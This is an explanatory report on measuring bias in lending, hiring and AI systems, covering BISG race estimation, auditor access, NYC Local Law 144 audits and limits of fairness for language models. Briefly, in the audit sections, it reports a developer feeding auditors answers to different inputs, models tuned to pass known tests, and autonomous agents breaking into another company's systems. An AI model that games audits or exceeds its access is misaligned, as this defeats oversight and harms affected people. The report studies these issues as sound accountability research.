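A company's model can discriminate by race even if the company doesn't know anyone's race. A company may assume otherwise, an idea researchers call fairness through unawareness. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy counterexample. Groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants. In group A, 70 live in a rich neighborhood and 30 in a poor one, and in group B it is the other way round. The lender looks only at income, and approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one. It therefore approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B without knowing anyone's race.

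Ignoring the attribute can also make predictions worse. Suppose members of one religious group tend to avoid borrowing, so a short credit history means little in their case. Among applicants with a short history, 80% of the group's members would repay, compared with 40% of everyone else. If there are equal numbers of each, a lender that ignores religion sees a 60% repayment rate. If it needs 70% to break even, it will refuse them all, including the religious group's members, who are a good risk on average. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) constructs a more extreme case, in which ignoring the attribute leaves both groups and the bank worse off.

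Deleting the attribute also removes the means of detecting a problem. One healthcare participant told Andrus and colleagues about a model that predicted worse sepsis outcomes for patients who spoke English as a second language. The team investigated and found that one cause was a lack of Spanish-language material about the infection. If someone had removed the language field to make the model fairer, the team would have had no reason to investigate.

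Some fairness fixes, such as the separate cutoffs that Hardt and colleagues proposed, require knowing each person's protected attribute for every decision. But Regulation B also prohibits lenders from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law provides otherwise (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). A lender that set a lower cutoff for one race would appear to break that rule, even if it had good reasons.

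Reweighing and adversarial training are safer in this respect because they use the attribute only during training. In hiring, the teams that Andrus and colleagues interviewed corrected for bias before deployment, on specially collected datasets, because they saw too many legal and practical obstacles to using demographic data afterwards. The law is less settled on whether training on race could itself count as unlawful treatment.

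Regulation B no longer covers disparate impact. However, lenders are still liable for disparate treatment, which includes using neutral criteria as stand-ins for race, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Under the federal credit rule, a lender therefore has less reason than before to measure a racial gap, and still can't use race to close it.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

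The usual workaround in US finance is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census data to turn a surname and an address into a probability for each racial group. In a case with only two groups, it works like this:

1. Look up the surname. Say that 60% of people with this surname belong to the first group and 40% to the second.
2. Look up the neighborhood. Say that 0.1% of all members of the first group live there, and 0.4% of all members of the second.
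3. Multiply the two figures for each group. The first group gets 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006, and the second gets 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016.
4. Divide each result by their sum, 0.0022. The person has a 27% chance of belonging to the first group and a 73% chance of belonging to the second.

This is Bayes' rule:

P(group | surname, address) = P(group | surname) × P(address | group) / (the sum of the same product over all groups).

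The surname made the first group more likely, but members of the second group are four times as likely to live in this neighborhood, which outweighs the evidence from the surname.

The multiplication is valid only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this fails. The census puts people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino and other backgrounds into one Asian category, and people named Gupta are more likely than others in that category to live in the eastern United States. The census figures also have to represent the people in the test, and a lender's applicants may not resemble the country as a whole.

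Even so, BISG's probabilities are generally well calibrated. Of the people given a 73% probability of belonging to a group, roughly 73% belong to it. US regulators have relied on the method, including in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a major auto lender, as Chen and colleagues note.

BISG estimates only race and ethnicity, and the surnames and addresses it uses reveal very little about disability or sexual orientation. One finance participant told Andrus and colleagues that regulators don't enforce the ban on discrimination based on sexuality because they know the data are hard to get.

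### How the estimate distorts the gap

Good probabilities for individuals can still produce a badly wrong figure for the gap between groups. It depends on how the analyst uses them.

A common method assigns each person to a group if their probability of belonging to it passes a threshold, and leaves out anyone who doesn't reach the threshold. In the two-neighborhood example, if the analyst knows only the address, everyone in the rich neighborhood has a 70% chance of belonging to group A. With a threshold of 50%, they all count as A, and everyone in the poor neighborhood counts as B. The approval rates then appear to be 100% for A and 0% for B, a gap of 100 percentage points, when the true gap is 40.

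Chen and colleagues proposed weighting instead. Each person in the rich neighborhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B, and the reverse in the poor one. This gives the correct approval rates, 70% for A and 30% for B.

But weighting worked here only because the lender treated neighbors alike. In a second example from the paper, the lender approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighborhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one. In a third case, the two groups' rates are swapped within each neighborhood, so the lender favors A.

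| Lender's policy | True gap (points) | Gap by threshold | Gap by weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats neighbors alike | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favors B among neighbors | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Favors A among neighbors | 30 | 54 | 22 |

The third row is the most worrying for weighting. This lender treats members of group B worse than their neighbors, and weighting underestimates the gap. It gives neighbors the same probability of being in group B whatever their race, so some of the difference in their treatment averages out.

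Chen and colleagues derived the size of the error. Write Y = 1 for an approval and Z for whatever the analyst uses to guess race. With a large sample, the error in a group's estimated approval rate is

−(average over Z of the covariance between group membership and Y, among people with the same Z) / (the group's share of all applicants).

In the third row, the covariance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.021 in each neighborhood. Each group makes up half of the applicants, so the error in each group's rate is 0.021 / 0.5 = 0.042, or 4.2 points. Group A's rate is too low by that amount and group B's is too high, which shrinks the gap by 8.4 points, from 30 to about 22.

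The team also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 where the applicants' race was known. They estimated race from the census tract alone because the public data contain no surnames. Thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% generally made the overstatement worse, and it also increased the share of applicants left out of the analysis from 6.5% to 63%. The low threshold did better only because two errors happened to offset each other, so it isn't a reliable general rule.

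This gives a company, or its opponent in court, another choice that affects the result. A lender could get a smaller gap by weighting and defend the method as more careful, while a plaintiff could get a larger gap by using a high threshold and defend that as more certain. The true gap may lie outside the range between the two figures, as the second row of the table shows.

### What newer estimators correct

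Weighting becomes accurate if the analyst predicts race from all the information that the lending model uses, because applicants with the same inputs get the same decision whatever their race. But census tables don't show race by credit history, so a lender would probably need to know the race of at least a sample of its applicants to build such a predictor.

McCartan and colleagues use a different method, called BIRDiE. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area and share the same other recorded characteristics. Under that assumption, the method can use differences in outcomes between surnames to estimate differences between races.

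Here is a simplified version for one neighborhood. Of the people with one surname, 80% belong to group A, and the lender approves 74% of them. Of the people with another surname, 30% belong to group A, and the lender approves 64%. If a and b are the two groups' approval rates, then

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.74 and 0.3a + 0.7b = 0.64.

The solution is a = 0.78 and b = 0.58, a gap of 20 percentage points. If each surname had the same number of people, weighting would have put the gap at about 5 points. BIRDiE applies the idea behind this solution to a very large number of surnames at once.

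The researchers tested BIRDiE on North Carolina's voter file, which records both race and party. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points. The most popular method based on BISG alone estimated it at 24.1 points, and BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5. This is a big improvement, but it may not carry over to loan decisions. BIRDiE's assumption also fails if a recruiter or a model responds to the surnames themselves, which is one kind of bias a company might be testing for.

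Another line of work, including *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021), uses quantification, which estimates what share of a set of people belongs to a group without trying to classify each person correctly. Some practitioners in the interview study thought such group-level estimates might ease worries about consent and dignity.

### Europe's permission to use sensitive data

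The EU has tried to remove one of the legal obstacles. Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act originally let developers of high-risk systems process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It did not cover companies that used those systems, or developers of other systems.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal extended the permission to developers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to the text published by the Austrian Parliament. The final agreement kept this wider scope but restored the "strict necessity" standard, Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

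The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deletes Article 10(5) and puts the permission in a new Article 4a. A company that relies on it must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents who has access.
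- It does not send the data to other parties or let them see the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data.

The newly covered companies may use the permission only for biases likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. The article says it doesn't oblige them to test for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have that duty from December 2027 at the earliest, but the permission is already available.

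This should reduce the legal doubt that practitioners described to Andrus and colleagues, because it gives a company a ground other than consent for processing the data. It does not require people to answer questions about their race or protect the company from liability for what it finds.

Two of the conditions could also make good testing harder. The ban on access by other parties seems, on a plain reading, to stop a company from giving the data to an outside auditor. And a company that deletes its labels after fixing a bias can't easily check whether the fix lasts. Amsterdam could check only because it still had the labels.

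Some digital-rights advocates have the opposite worry. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) says the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards for special-category data. The rules may change again, because a separate "data omnibus" would amend the GDPR itself. It isn't law yet, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that member states agreed on their position in October 2026.

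### Surveys, third parties and encryption

The simplest alternative to guessing people's race, sex or disability is to ask them. In the interview study of US financial companies, one participant called the response rates to optional surveys incredibly low, and that participant's company used the answers only to check its estimates. Asking has worked better in hiring. Most pymetrics applicants didn't report their race, but so many people applied that researchers could still test individual positions for bias. A small company with the same response rate would learn very little. People who answer may also differ from those who don't, and a larger sample won't correct that.

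A company could have an independent, trusted third party collect the sensitive data, run the tests and return only the results. Andrus and colleagues discussed several proposals of this kind, but no working example. They also warned that the third party would face the same hard questions about which groups to test and what to do about a gap, and that these questions might go unanswered.

Some US lenders do something similar in-house. A compliance team holds the inferred race data, tests each finished model, and sends it back if the results look discriminatory. The engineers never see the data, which makes it harder for them to game the test, but they also may not learn what was wrong with their model.

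Encrypted computation has progressed further than the use of third parties, at least at LinkedIn. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines BISG with a small survey of members' self-reported race or ethnicity. The system protects the data with secure two-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data, and homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add up numbers while they are still encrypted. It also uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to the results so that they reveal very little about any one member.

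LinkedIn has used the system to measure fairness for the people who appear in its results and for the people who view them. This is good evidence that a large company can measure racial gaps without giving its analysts a list of members' races. But encryption doesn't correct the errors in BISG, so the accuracy of the figures still depends on the estimator and on who answered the survey. The added noise also matters most for the smallest groups, where sampling error is already worst. The system covers only US members' race and ethnicity, and outsiders would need LinkedIn's cooperation to check the figures.

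## Can an outside auditor check a company's claims?

Readers outside LinkedIn have to trust that the company calculated its fairness figures correctly from suitable data. An outside auditor can check more, but only if the company or the law gives them access.

### What an auditor can learn at each level of access

Suppose the bank in the earlier lending example announces that it approves 90% of good payers in both groups and hires an auditor to confirm this. If the auditor sees only a published summary, they can check whether the percentages match the counts and whether the bank left out a group or a criterion, but not whether the counts are true.

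With black-box access, the auditor can submit their own applications and see the decisions. They might change only the postcode and see whether the decision changes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this level of access, because it gives them concrete evidence about the system and works for any kind of model. But black-box access doesn't show who applies to the bank, so the auditor can't use it alone to calculate real selection rates.

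*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes other weaknesses of black-box testing. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so finding no problem doesn't prove that there is none. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. And a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

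The bank's records would show who applies. If they include each applicant's group, the bank's decision and any repayment, the auditor can calculate the selection rates and precision, and break them down by branch or type of loan. The bank's claim about good payers would still rest partly on an estimate, because it also covers applicants the bank refused. The auditor also has to trust that the bank handed over every record.

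White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's internals, such as its weights and the values it computes on the way to an answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a language model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. White-box access also lets them train a second model to guess a user's politics from the first model's internal values. If the second model can't, that is stronger evidence that the first model doesn't pander in this way than finding no pandering in the conversations. An auditor could try the same with race or sex, although a failed guess might only mean that the second model was too weak.

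Casper and colleagues call access to development records "outside-the-box" access. These records include training data, code, documentation and internal test results. They can reveal, for example, that an unrepresentative group of people labelled the training data. They matter a lot for fairness claims because of d-hacking. If a company ran forty tests and published the best one, or found a less discriminatory alternative and rejected it, only its records would show this.

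No single kind of auditor sees everything. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often notice behavior that doesn't appear in controlled tests, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out. An auditor may also test a different system from the one the company uses.

### When more access helps

Auditors usually ask for more access to the model, but more data may help them more when they are measuring a gap between groups. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small models on synthetic data. The gap between two groups' average predictions varied widely across the models. They then trained neural networks to act as auditors and estimate each model's gap from 4 to 100 queries. At the lowest level of access, the auditing network saw only the model's predictions. Higher levels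 added the model's raw scores and then its hidden layers. The number of queries and the size of the auditing network mattered more than the level of access. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, and sampling error is the main obstacle to measuring it.

In a separate experiment on 1,500 models, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Access to the model's internals determined whether the auditor could detect this cheating, and the layers closest to the input were the most useful.

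These were very small models, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to a commercial hiring system. Still, the second experiment shows a weakness in the argument for black-box audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the results of these audits as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but that is true only if the company gives auditors the same answers as everyone else.

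Even if the company answers honestly, an audit may not reach a verdict. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a procedure for auditors who can make only a limited number of queries. The auditor tests one person's data at a time and keeps comparing two explanations of the results so far. One is the best-fitting explanation in which the gap between groups exceeds the regulator's tolerance, and the other is the best-fitting one in which it doesn't. The audit ends when one fits much better than the other, or without a verdict if the queries run out first.

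Suppose the regulator tolerates a gap of up to 10 percentage points. The table compares the best explanation of the results in which the gap is larger than that with the best one in which it isn't. Each number shows how many times as likely the results are under the first explanation as under the second.

| Approval rates in the two groups | 100 people per group | 400 people per group |
|---|---|---|
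| 60% and 40% | 2.8 | 59 |
| 56% and 44% | 1.04 | 1.2 |

Quadrupling the sample makes the audit nearly conclusive in the first row but hardly helps in the second, where the gap is only slightly too large. In experiments by Pitsiorlas and colleagues, too, audits of models close to the tolerance often ended without a verdict. Equal opportunity took more data to audit than demographic parity, because equal opportunity counts only people whose true outcome is favorable. Letting the auditor see scores as well as decisions shortened some audits but helped little near the tolerance.

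Companies resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. Casper and colleagues think safeguards from other industries could reduce this risk to roughly what companies already accept from their own employees. Auditors could run their tests on the company's servers without being able to copy the model, or work on-site in a secure room, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. A company could also give auditors a mock model and mock data for developing their tests, then run the finished tests on the real model and data.

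### Cryptographic proofs

A company could in principle prove a fairness figure without showing anyone its model. The method is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces other people that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. In outline:

1. The company publishes a commitment, a short code that it computes from the model's weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but the company can't later swap in a different model without the code failing to match.
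2. It makes a similar commitment to the test data, then runs the model on the data and calculates, say, the impact ratio.
3. It publishes the ratio along with a proof that this ratio came from the committed model and the committed data. Anyone can check the proof.

This would rule out a false figure. If the company also attached a proof to each decision about a real person, that person could check that the company had used the same model on them. But the proof guarantees nothing about the data. A company could commit to a convenient sample, or to one with wrong race labels, and still produce a valid proof, so someone independent would still have to choose the data and the metric.

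Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, because the proof has to cover every arithmetic step. The computation grows with the size of the model and the number of people in the test, so proofs are easiest to produce for the compact models that many lenders use and hardest for language models with billions of parameters. For many companies, it would probably be cheaper to let an auditor examine the model in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement.

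### What New York City's Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main real-world test of outside auditing. The city passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024).

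The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess people for hiring or promotion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out three main duties:

- An independent auditor must have carried out a bias audit of the tool within the past year.
- The employer must publish a summary on its website, including the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each group.
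- The employer must notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before it uses the tool.

The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) attributes this omission partly to industry lobbying.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates a group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. In DCWP's worked example, a résumé screener selects 215 of 412 white men (52.2%), the highest rate of any group, and 95 of 226 Black men (42.0%), so the impact ratio for Black men is 0.806.

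Some tools only score people and leave the selection to the employer. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median. The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's. In DCWP's example of a "culture fit" score, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82.

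The scoring formula can miss a large disparity in who gets interviewed. Say 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are interviewed at a quarter of the men's rate. Employers often set their own cutoffs, as Gerchick and colleagues note, so the median may be unrelated to how they use the tool.

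There is no passing mark. A guide for employers, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds. In the culture-fit example, the lowest ratio is 0.33, for Asian women, and the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination would still apply. (The example includes only 12 Asian women, so the ratio is not strong evidence of anything.)

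Employers also judge for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. If two employers use identical software, it could be that only one needs an audit, because the other says its recruiters give the score no more weight than a candidate's experience.

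At best, an auditor under Local Law 144 works from company data, and the public sees a summary. The law puts no duty on the vendor that built the tool, and Wright and colleagues point out that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's software and training data.

### Why a missing audit proves so little

Wright and colleagues tested the law about five months after it took effect. They had 155 students act as job seekers and look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

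These numbers don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. If no audit can be found, the employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is outside the law's scope. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have hidden the report somewhere obscure on its website, or done the audit and decided not to publish it. Notices are even harder to track, because employers may send them by email or post.

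An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is complying, because only the employer knows whether the law applies to it. The researchers call this "null compliance". Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit with a low impact ratio could help start one. An employer with bad results might well prefer to risk the fine. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, and the researchers suspect this is partly because employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

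### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city kept no central collection, so a team of six spent hundreds of hours searching websites. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had saved it properly.

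The team's final set contained 44 reports from 31 organizations, covering 116 audits, where an audit means the results for one tool and one position. The team found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. Such software often includes automated screening, but not all of it would fall under the law, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many companies broke the law.

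Many of the audits were incomplete or inconsistent:

| Finding | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| Date of the tool's first use not identifiable, although the law requires it | 86% |
| Job or position not identifiable | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |

The law's formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so an impact ratio can't be above 1. Some auditors evidently divided by a different group's rate, often because they disagreed about which groups to include. The law also lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so ratios for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants were frequently missing.

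The 53% figure is consistent with the earlier finding that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, because one audit can report more than 20 ratios. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some of the reported low ratios will reflect chance and others real disparities, and the summaries rarely give enough detail to tell which. All of them came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex.

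Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use. The law lets auditors pool these records from several employers, even if the employers were hiring for different kinds of jobs. Pooling can hide disparities, as the pymetrics study showed. In many cases, pooling also made it impossible to tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue.

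Another 16% of reports used test data, which the law allows when there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit. DCWP set no requirements for what test data should look like. One audit used a random number generator to invent the applicants' scores, and another used data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. Audits like these don't measure how the tool treats real applicants. For the remaining 9% of reports, the researchers couldn't tell what kind of data the auditor had used.

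### How the missing applicants could change the results

In several audits, race or sex was unknown for more than half of the people. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) doesn't let auditors estimate the missing data with methods such as BISG, which infers race from surname and address, so auditors leave these people out of the calculation and report how many they left out.

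Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

The lower figure assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them all. The upper figure assumes that it selected them all.

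For example, say a tool selects 45 of 100 known Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the most-selected group. The reported impact ratio is 0.9. If another 50 applicants have no recorded race, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 45/150 to 95/150, or 30% to 63%. If the white rate stays at 50%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27.

Under these assumptions, 70% of the ratios in the audits that disclosed the number of missing people could have been below 0.8. But the researchers acknowledge that the unknown applicants are very unlikely to all belong to the same group. They also calculated this share assuming that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. In the example, if 20% of known applicants are Black, then 10 of the 50 unknown applicants are counted as Black. The group's lowest possible selection rate is then 45/110,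 or 41%, and its lowest possible ratio is 0.82. Across the audits, the share of ratios that could have been below 0.8 dropped from 70% to 28%.

The calculation shows that many audits with a reassuring ratio lacked the data to support it. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools discriminate. Even the 28% relies on pessimistic lower bounds, and both percentages include ratios that were already below 0.8 as published.

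### How the city enforced the law

For the first two years, DCWP relied mainly on complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and was taking an "education-first approach" (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The agency had not received a significant number of complaints, which is unsurprising because applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them, let alone whether the law covers it.

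In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the work of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) from July 2023 to June 2025, and called its enforcement of the city's AI hiring law "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP.

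Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out these bias audits. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, they report that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. They also report that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

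All 32 companies had published an audit, because DCWP took their names from lists that outside researchers had compiled. So the review couldn't find employers that should have published an audit and hadn't, which is probably the more serious violation. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it had that power and rarely used it.

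DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of bias audits. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

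In 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, expanded DCWP's budget and staff. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, was known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in the fall Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws. A bill filed in May would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP to handle complaints about hiring, housing and credit decisions (Hoodline (2026)).

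So the agency is now better equipped to enforce Local Law 144, but it is unclear whether the agency has fined anyone under the law. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025, and most of Levine's published initiatives concern consumer issues such as pricing and subscriptions.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144, the employer or the vendor hires the auditor. DCWP's rule disqualifies anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. But auditors need no license or approval, and the rule doesn't stop a company from looking for a lenient one.

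An auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to avoid reporting bad results. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared whether each tool had "passed" various standards. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on any standard, even though some of the audits lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. That is suspicious, but companies whose tools failed may not have published the results.

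Companies pay for their own financial audits too, but US law puts more controls on the auditors. Casper and colleagues explain that registered auditors must follow the common standards of a public oversight board, and that agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission enforce the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on conflicts of interest. Bias auditing in New York has no equivalent controls. Two new bills in California move towards independent oversight of workplace AI, but Belsky (2026) reports in *California creates independent AI auditors* that questions remain about who would oversee the auditors.

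An auditor with no financial ties can still lack independence if the company controls what they can examine. Goyal and colleagues give an example from outside fairness. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. If a company can set such terms after a serious security incident, it can presumably set them for a routine bias audit.

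Goyal and colleagues see a trade-off between a few evaluators who work inside a company with deep access and more outsiders who have greater independence but less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of audits for the most advanced AI systems in which access and independence increase together. At the bottom of the scale, auditors face lighter independence requirements and take the company's statements largely at face value. Further up, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves over months.

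Auditors probably can't gain both independence and access unless someone other than the company chooses them and decides what they see. A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fee charged to employers. A court can also impose an outside verifier, as one did on Meta.

### What a weak first law achieved

As Wright and colleagues acknowledge, Local Law 144 did create a market for bias auditors and make new information about hiring tools public. The law may also have changed some employers' behavior. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some had stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether that helped applicants depends on what replaced the tools, because human recruiters can also be biased, and no law makes employers publish figures on them.

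In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) draw on audits under Local Law 144 to identify problems with the law's data requirements, the groups it covers and its metrics. They hope that other cities and states will write better laws as a result. Both work for Eticas, a company with its own software for these audits.

A poor audit may be worse than none if people believe it. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. The law also exposes employers to lawsuits if they publish honest figures, while those that publish nothing have so far faced little risk. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it, or just making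 it harder to monitor.

The defence of Local Law 144 as a first step seems fair, but the law has helped researchers and auditors more than job applicants. Even for researchers, its summaries are a poor substitute for the underlying applications. The pymetrics study could test each position separately because the researchers had those applications, which the law doesn't require anyone to release.

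Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place, and that old audits stay available in a standard, machine-readable format. These changes would make audits easier to find and compare, but they wouldn't fix null compliance. A law could address that problem by requiring every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses a covered tool and, if not, to explain why. An investigator could then check the explanation.

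## Why are general-purpose language models harder to test for bias?

A bias audit under New York's law needs a tool that scores or selects people and a set of applicants to count. A large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to produce new text, often has neither that purpose nor a set of applicants. An applicant may use it to write a résumé, and an employer may use the same model to decide which résumés to reject.

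The standard fairness criteria compare how often each group gets a favorable decision. When a language model writes a fairy tale, it makes no such decision, so demographic parity can't be measured. Equal opportunity also requires an actual outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid, and a fairy tale doesn't have one. Even when the model is used to make decisions, its developer doesn't know who the applicants will be. A bank can test a lending model on its own records, but the developer of a general-purpose model would need records from every bank and employer that might use it.

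### The argument that a fair language model is impossible

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose model can't satisfy any nontrivial fairness metric across all its uses.

They argue that part of the difficulty comes from the training data. A lender can delete the column for sex, but in text, sensitive information is part of the sentences themselves. They give the example of a sentence saying that Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time in South America. Without "Portugal", the sentence stops making sense. Language models can also guess an author's age, sex and location from the text.

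What counts as fair also depends on the task. Sex shouldn't affect a loan decision, but a model may need it to give medical advice or to edit an email about a conflict between colleagues. Removing information about sex to make loan decisions fairer can therefore make the model worse at other tasks.

The variety of populations a general-purpose model is used on also makes it harder to test. Anthis and colleagues rely on *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021), which proved that no way of encoding data about people can guarantee demographic parity (equal selection rates across groups) for every population. Suppose a model accepts graduates and rejects everyone else. In a town where half of each group has a degree, it selects 50% of each. In a town where everyone in group A has a degree and nobody in group B does, it selects 100% of group A and 0% of group B. Any model that accepts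 some people and rejects others will fail in the same way on a population where one group contains only people it accepts and the other only people it rejects.

Combining fair models can also produce an unfair system. Suppose two screening models each pass 50 of the 100 applicants in each group, and an employer interviews only people who pass both. If the models pass the same 50 people in group A but entirely different people in group B, the employer interviews 50 people from A and nobody from B.

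Finally, Anthis and colleagues consider fairness to the people who produce content. A search engine can give coffee shops or websites equal exposure, but a chatbot that explains how to roast coffee may send no visitors to the websites it learned from.

### How much this rules out

The argument about populations applies to small models too. The mortgage models that Black and colleagues moved from Boston to a more rural area had the same problem. But nobody can name the population a language model was built for.

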